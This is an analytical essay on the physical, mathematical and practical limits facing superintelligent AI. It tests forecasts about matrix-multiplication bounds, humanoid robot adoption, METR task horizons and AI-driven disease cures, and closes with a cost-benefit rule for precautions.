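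Chaos is harder to overcome. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow until they ruin the forecast. Suppose an error doubles every two days. Measurements 1,000 times as accurate would add about 20 days of useful forecast, because the error would have to double about ten more times to reach the same size. Another 20 days would require measurements a million times as accurate as the original ones. A superintelligence could design better instruments, but it couldn't get the extra days by thinking harder about the old measurements.

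Human institutions can delay the use of even a finished invention, as hospitals and factories often have. Amodei expects a very intelligent system to get around some of these obstacles over time, but not around the laws of physics.

Some of those laws set limits that anyone can calculate, even for a machine that nobody has designed. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, gives the example of engines that turn heat into work. The most efficient engine possible converts this share of the heat:

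maximum efficiency = 1 − (cold temperature ÷ hot temperature)

With steam at 600°C (873 kelvin, measured from absolute zero) and surroundings at 20°C (293 kelvin), the maximum efficiency of a power station is 66%. The best coal-fired stations reach about 45%, so a perfect design at those temperatures would get less than 50% more electricity from the same coal. A superintelligence might prefer solar panels or fusion, which would avoid this limit but not the conservation of energy.

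### A superhuman chess player

The same post uses chess to suggest what vast superiority looks like when the rules are fixed. In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. After less than a day of training, it outplayed Stockfish, the leading chess program. The post's author expects that AlphaZero would win 100 games before all the world's grandmasters, working together and taking a day over each move, won one.

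AlphaZero nevertheless mostly did what good players do, only better and more consistently, and found no secret shortcut to victory. It rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries. Researchers who examined its workings found quantities that human players also use, such as the difference in value between the two sides' pieces. Experts can follow most of its moves. It also lost 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish.

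The post also argues that AlphaZero couldn't overcome a bad enough start. It gives the program an Elo rating of about 3,500 and a grandmaster 2,500, and estimates that losing the queen would lower AlphaZero's rating by 2,000. At 1,500, it should score only about 0.3% of the points against the grandmaster. This estimate probably underrates the program. Another engine, Leela, has since learned to play without its queen and has beaten strong players that way, mostly in fast games.

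Chess can't settle the question, because a chess program can't add a piece, bribe its opponent or leave the board. A commenter on the post noted that superior intelligence matters little in noughts and crosses, more in chess and still more in Go. Real life offers far more moves than Go, so AlphaZero may be a poor guide to how strange a superintelligence's plans would look. It is a better guide to the effect of rules that nobody can change, such as the laws of physics.

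### A limit that AI proved

Mathematicians can sometimes prove that no method can beat a certain limit, however clever its inventor. In November 2026, AI proved such a limit for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), an operation that takes up much of AI models' computing time.

The school method for multiplying two grids of numbers with *n* rows and *n* columns finds each number in the product by multiplying *n* pairs of numbers and adding the results. The product contains *n*² numbers, so the method takes *n*³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two grids with seven multiplications instead of eight. A large grid can be split into four blocks, and each block into four smaller ones, so the saving can be repeated at every level. According to Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones*, multiplying two grids with 1,024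 rows and columns takes 1,073,741,824 multiplications with the school method and 282,475,249 with Strassen's.

Researchers compare methods by their exponent, the power of *n* at which the work grows. The table shows how much the work grows for each exponent when the grids double in width and height.

| Method | Exponent | Growth in work when *n* doubles |
|---|---|---|
| School method | 3 | 8 times |
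| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 7 times |
| Best known in 2024 | 2.371 | 5.2 times |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 4.8 times |
| What many researchers hoped for | 2 | 4 times |

Nobody could get the exponent below 2, because any method has to write down all *n*² numbers in the answer. Many researchers thought 2 was achievable, and Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) describes their long effort to reach it.

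In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the exponent for matrix multiplication could be lowered to 9/4, or 2.25. The proof showed that suitable methods exist without giving one, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) then supplied one. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) showed that the techniques behind the result could not produce a lower exponent, but a different approach still might, just as humans got higher off the ground by building helicopters instead of learning to jump higher.

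On 24 November OpenAI's model ruled out that possibility. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains the proof, which works by contradiction. If someone had a method with an exponent below 9/4, they could use it to repeatedly shrink certain networks that check whether all the words in a list are different. The networks would end up smaller than the minimum size that other results have established, so no such method can exist.

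OpenAI formalised the exponent in the proof language Lean. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that three proof checkers accepted it in an outside audit of methods that don't use division. The article also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that software can verify a proof before mathematicians understand the ideas in it. People can therefore learn that a limit is real before they understand why.

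Human readers may also find more in a machine's proof than its owner noticed. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams spotted an important intermediate result that OpenAI had not announced while reading the long paper containing the proof. By their analysis, it shows that the number of logic gates needed to check a list for duplicates must grow faster than the list. Researchers had been trying to prove something of this kind since the early 1970s.

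A superintelligence will never multiply large matrices with an exponent of 2. But the theorem behind this limit covers only exact multiplication of arbitrary matrices, and it counts arithmetic operations. A machine could still use more chips, accept approximate answers, or solve its problem without multiplying the matrices.

### A limit that wasn't there

A month earlier, another AI system had broken two supposed limits that nobody had proved. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. For the list −7, 1, 2, 5, the answer is yes, because −7 + 2 + 5 = 0. The standard method takes about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers. The other concerned all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the shortest route between every two places on a map. The standard methods take about *n*³ steps for *n* places.

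Decades of work had produced only slight improvements, too small to change either exponent. Many researchers came to assume that the exponents could not fall, and used this assumption to argue that dozens of other problems were hard. They also had proofs that certain restricted kinds of program could not beat *n*² for 3SUM, but those proofs did not cover other kinds of program.

Anthropic's Claude found another way to solve 3SUM and APSP. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) simplifies and strengthens Claude's method, and Claude then checked the main results in Lean. Earlier researchers had shown how to turn both problems into questions about a few selected entries in the product of two long, thin matrices. The usual methods calculate every entry, but Claude's splits the calculation into branches and follows only those that lead to an entry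 it needs.

The method's main ingredients date from 1981 and 1982, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other ingredients and failed. Experts had therefore missed a possible method for more than forty years, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares. But the experts could understand the method once they saw it, which a chimp could not do with a helicopter, and *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) appeared by the end of the month.

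The gain in speed is tiny. The exponent for 3SUM fell from 2 to 1.9992, and the one for shortest paths from 3 to 2.9995. For a list of a billion numbers, the new exponent alone would save less than 2% of the work. To halve the work, the list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, while the observable universe has around 10⁸⁰ atoms. The new method would be much slower than the old one on any real list, because the exponent leaves out an enormous fixed overhead. The discovery matters to theorists because it removes their reason for thinking that many other problems are hard, but it won't make route planning faster.

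Unlike 9/4, the new exponents are not proven minimums. Alman and Vassilevska Williams think the exponents can probably be lowered further, and had already found slightly lower ones with more complicated methods. A program for 3SUM has to read all *n* numbers, so the best possible exponent could be anywhere between 1 and 1.9992.

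## How can a claim about future machines be tested?

The belief that 3SUM takes about *n*² steps was so exact that lowering the exponent by 0.0008 refuted it. Forecasts about machines are rarely that precise, but six checks would make most of them much easier to test:

1. Say what the machine will do, by when, how often it will succeed, what it will cost and how much people will help it. Buntz (2025), in *The $15 billion bet*, quotes a prediction that "many homes" will have a humanoid robot, but probably not until 2030. "Many" could mean ten thousand or fifty million.
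2. Name something the machine still won't be able to do. Bernt Børnich, the head of 1X, did this on the podcast Moonshots (2025). He said his home robots would not cook at first, because nobody could guarantee the safety of a robot carrying boiling water.
3. Describe an observation that would show the claim to be wrong.
4. Say whether the claim is about what a machine can do or how many people will use it.
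5. Compare the case with at least two reference classes, including one that points to a different answer.
6. Give a probability.

In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported Elon Musk's prediction that by 2030 there will "probably be more Optimus robots that are great surgeons" than there are surgeons on Earth. The prediction has a date and a number to compare against, and "probably" suggests a chance of more than 50%. But Musk doesn't say what makes a robot a great surgeon, or whether a person may control it. The second question matters because surgeons already operate through robot arms. The prediction also combines a claim about the robots' skill with claims that Tesla will build over a million of them and that hospitals will accept them.

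A better version of the claim would be that by the end of 2030, Optimus robots will remove 1,000 gallbladders without a human operator and cause no more complications than experienced surgeons do. Even if that came true, it would not show how many robot surgeons there were.

### When the claim is that a machine won't do something

Sceptics should go through the same checks, but instead of a limit they should name the least impressive achievement that would prove them wrong.

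The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of AI companies, predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that home humanoids would be "all demo and very little product" in 2026. By his own count, 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 were right, so his predictions can fail. But people disagree about what AGI is, and he gave no number for "very little." According to The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*, 1X hopes to make 10,000 robots in the factory's first year. If it sold them all, Marcus could still call that very little, since only about one in 13,000 American households would have one. He could make the robot prediction easier to test by predicting, with 90% confidence, that fewer than 5,000 humanoids would be doing chores without a remote operator in American homes at the end of 2026.

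Sceptics can also confuse capability with deployment. *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*, a prediction market question, is about whether anyone will have developed such a robot before 2030. Traders put the chance at 52%. Somebody could agree with them and still be almost certain that few families will own one by then.

### Robots in a tenth of American homes

Brooks says the head of a humanoid robot company, whom he doesn't name, forecast that humanoids will be in 10% of US households by 2030. He paraphrases the forecast without mentioning whether robots that people control remotely would count.

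The United States has roughly 130 million households, so the forecast requires about 13 million robots. If each robot needed a remote operator for just an hour a day, that would take 1.6 million people working eight hours a day, seven days a week. Børnich said in 2025 that remote operators did many of the chores he scheduled for the robot in his house.

Fortune (2026) reports that Bank of America expects manufacturers to ship 90,000 humanoids worldwide in 2026. EconoTimes' *Musk Sees 100 Million Humanoid Robots by 2031* (2026) reports that the research firm Frost & Sullivan counted 36,000 sold in the first half of the year. But that count includes small, wheeled and pre-programmed models. Only 6,000 of the robots were full-size humanoids with AI that could plausibly learn housework.

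Suppose that companies sell *s* robots in 2026 and that sales then grow by a factor of *g* each year. To reach the target by the end of 2030, they need:

*s* × (1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + *g*⁴) = 13 million

The most favorable assumptions are that all 90,000 robots count, each goes to a different American home, and none breaks. Sales would then have to grow by a factor of 3.15 every year. If only the full-size AI models count, and companies sell 12,000 of them in 2026, the factor is about 5.5.

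The table starts from 90,000 and shows how many robots companies would sell worldwide at slower rates of growth.

| Rate of growth | Factor per year | Robots sold, 2026 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Total Falcon 9 launches, over eight years | 1.38 | 0.9 million |
| The iPhone, according to Børnich | 1.7 | 1.7 million |
| Bank of America's forecast for humanoids | 1.9 | 2.4 million |
| Rate needed for 10% of US households | 3.15 | 13 million |

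Consumer hardware can spread as fast as the forecast requires. Apple released the iPad in April 2010 and sold about 15 million that year, and by the end of 2011 about a tenth of American adults owned a tablet. Brooks is wrong to write that no technology "has ever come close to scaling at that rate".

But a tablet is a poor comparison for a humanoid. The first iPad cost $499, whereas 1X plans to charge $499 a month for its robot, according to Sifted. Apple's suppliers already made phones by the tens of millions and could make tablets from similar parts. Børnich thinks a humanoid is closer to a complicated refrigerator. Because each robot takes longer to assemble than an iPhone, he expects a shortage of factory workers if robots ever sell as well. His solution is to have robots build robots. That may work eventually, but the robots would have to learn factory work before they could help meet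 a 2030 deadline.

Musk has predicted at least 100 million humanoids worldwide by 2031, according to EconoTimes, but several other optimistic forecasts fall far short of 13 million. 1X wants to be making more than 100,000 robots a year by the end of 2027. Even if it sold that many during 2027 and then grew as fast as the iPhone, it would have sold only about a million by the end of 2030. JPMorgan expects American factories to make 300,000 to 400,000 humanoids in 2030 (Gunn, 2026, *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 units by 2030, JPMorgan says*). At the higher rate, making 13 million would take more than 30 years, though American families could also buy Chinese robots. The Metaculus question *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) covered sales of robots for domestic work before 2031. The median forecast was 4.7 million worldwide, with a quarter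 of the probability above 11.3 million. But only 17 people took part, and a later version with 23 participants gave 3.5 million.

Marr reports that Morgan Stanley also expects 10% of American households to have a humanoid robot, but by 2050, which is a much more reasonable date.

We can start judging the company head's forecast before 2030. Even on the most favorable assumption, about 280,000 robots must reach American homes in 2027 and 890,000 in 2028. If sales fall short, later growth will have to be even faster. The forecast is admirably clear, but it probably has less than a 1% chance of coming true.

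### Software tasks that take a month

METR's November 2026 report gave a top time horizon of 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months. If that growth continues, the time until models reach a longer horizon is:

months = doubling time × log₂(new horizon ÷ 27)

A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000. The table starts from METR's report and also shows the results if the doubling time returns to the seven months METR found in 2025.

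| Length of task | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month | 2.6 | 9.5 months (September 2027) | 18 months (June 2028) |
| Working year | 6.2 | 22 months (October 2028) | 43 months (July 2030) |

The true rate may lie in between. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, mentions a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Growing from that to 27 hours in about a year takes 2.5 doublings, or one every 4.8 months. The comparison is rough, but at that rate models would reach a horizon of one working month around December 2027.

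An error in the starting point matters less than an error in the doubling time. If errors in measuring how long people take have made the 27-hour figure wrong by a factor of 2.3, the dates at the faster rate shift by only about four months.

The success rate makes a bigger difference. All these dates are for models that succeed half the time. If the chance of success falls with the length of a task as in the earlier example where *k* was 1, a model needs two more doublings to finish month-long tasks 80% of the time. At the faster rate, that moves the date from September 2027 to April 2028. Requiring 99% success would move it to about the end of August 2029. Those dates assume the shape of the curve stays the same, and nobody knows whether it will.

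It will also be hard to tell whether the forecast has come true. METR (2026) acknowledged in February that the tasks behind its original measurements mostly took people eight hours or less. Having two people attempt each of 50 month-long tasks would take 16,700 hours of work. For year-long tasks it would take 200,000 hours, or a hundred working years, and anyone who wants real timings by October 2028 has to start by October 2027. METR could estimate the times instead, but then an error in the estimates could look like progress in AI.

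Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often share METR's chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. The curve can't support that conclusion by itself, because it leaves out:

- work outside software, and work whose results are hard to check, where Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way;
- the cost of running the model and of finding the mistakes in a month of its work;
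- the ability to keep a job going, which involves remembering past decisions and noticing that the goal has changed;
- whether employers will change how they work so that they can use it.

A model that can finish 167 separate one-hour jobs, about a month of work, may still fail at a month-long project in which an early mistake ruins the work that depends on it.

One version that passes the checks is that by the end of 2027, a public model will complete at least 25 of 50 new month-long software tasks, without human help and for less than a programmer would charge. A count of 24 would refute it. Models would reach this success rate a few months before the deadline at the faster doubling time and about five months after it at the slower one, so even odds are a reasonable starting point for the success rate alone. The cost condition makes the whole claim a little less likely.

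### "A superintelligence could cure most diseases within a few years"

This claim is much harder to test. Because of the word "could", a believer can always defend it by saying that the machine would have succeeded if people had let it try. "Most diseases" is also ambiguous. Doctors recognise more than 10,000 diseases, most of them rare, so a machine could cure the majority and barely reduce the number of deaths, or cure heart disease and cancer and leave most diseases uncured.

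"Cure" needs a definition too. Hepatitis C patients take pills for about 12 weeks, and doctors consider them cured if they have no detectable virus 12 weeks after finishing. But Huntington's, an inherited disease, usually appears in middle age. Proving directly that a treatment given to 20-year-olds prevents it could take decades, even if a machine designed the treatment quickly.

To make the claim testable, suppose a believer and a sceptic choose 200 serious diseases in advance and agree on a cure for each that doctors could confirm within a year. The machine designs a drug in a day, and the rest takes this long:

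- laboratory and animal tests: 6 months
- small human trials for safety and dose: 6 months
- finding patients for a large trial: 6 months
- treatment: 3 months
- waiting to see whether the disease returns: 12 months

That comes to 33 months, though the figures are invented and some trials would be quicker. Covid vaccines were in public use less than a year after the virus's genome was published, partly because so many people were catching the disease that the trials soon produced results. But on this timetable, if a drug fails at the end, there is too little time to start again and finish within five years.

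The machine would therefore need to be right the first time or test many drugs at once. At present, roughly one in ten of the drugs that enter human trials wins approval, and most of those treat a disease without curing it. Suppose, generously, that one in ten were a cure. Then with seven drugs for each disease, the chance that at least one works is:

1 − 0.9⁷ = 0.52

Curing just over half of the 200 diseases would take 1,400 drugs in trials. Even that is optimistic, because the formula assumes that each drug succeeds or fails independently, and drugs for the same disease often fail together when scientists have misunderstood its cause. If the machine could raise the success rate above one in two, it would need only one drug per disease. So the claim depends largely on how much better a superintelligence would be at predicting what a drug will do in a human body.

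The rewritten claim is that the machine will cure at least 101 of the 200 diseases in controlled trials within five years of outperforming leading scientists on an agreed set of research problems. If fewer than 101 diseases had a drug in a large trial by the end of the third year, the machine would almost certainly miss the target. Without the agreed research problems, a believer could respond to failure by saying that the machine was not a real superintelligence.

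A believer might object that the machine wouldn't need trials because it could simulate patients. That could be true, but it is a separate claim, and researchers can start testing it now. They could give today's best model the details of 100 finished trials whose results are still secret, and have it predict which drugs worked. If successive models did no better than experienced drug developers, the objection would look weak. If they were right 95% of the time, sceptics whose argument relies on trials taking a long time would have to reconsider.

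The claim should also include a limit. For example, a cure for dementia couldn't bring back a memory if the disease had destroyed every physical trace of it.

Part of the claim can't be tested yet, because the five-year test requires a superintelligence and weaker machines may be a poor guide to it. Regulators might also stop the trials before the test produced an answer. Amodei's limiting factors, such as missing data and slow experiments, are reasons to doubt the claim, but we can't tell from them how many of the delays a superintelligence would avoid.

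### What the checks cannot do

A precise claim can still be wrong. The forecast about robots in 10% of homes does better on the checks than "robots will one day be common in homes", but the vague forecast is far more likely to come true. The checks help people find out who is right and by how much. They don't make a forecaster better informed, so someone who has learned to write in dates and percentages may sound more reliable than they are.

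Probabilities are also hard to check when an event is rare. Suppose one person thinks a technology has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster each year, and another thinks it has none. Thirty years without a disaster would be 97% likely even if the first person were right. Such a record would therefore be weak evidence against the first person's view, and only a disaster would settle the disagreement.

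In such cases, precautions can make sense before anyone can test the claim. When the Apollo 11 astronauts returned from the Moon in 1969, NASA quarantined them for about three weeks in case they had brought back dangerous microbes. Few scientists expected any, but nobody had examined people returning from the Moon before, and an epidemic would have been far worse than the quarantine.

A simple rule helps to decide when a precaution is worth its cost. It is worth paying for if the chance of the disaster is greater than:

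cost of the precaution ÷ (harm of the disaster × share of the risk that the precaution removes)

A $1 billion precaution that halves the risk of a $1 trillion disaster is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 0.2%. People who put the chance at 1% and people who put it at 20% can therefore agree to pay for it.

The rule is open to abuse, because anyone can justify almost any precaution by imagining a large enough harm. If the harm is infinite, even the tiniest probability is enough to justify the precaution. This repeats the mistake of imagining magic, but about a disaster instead of a machine. People who want an expensive precaution should give reasons for their probability, show that the precaution would reduce the risk, and account for the harm it might do, such as delaying a useful medicine. The less a precaution costs and the easier it is to undo, the less evidence they should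 need.
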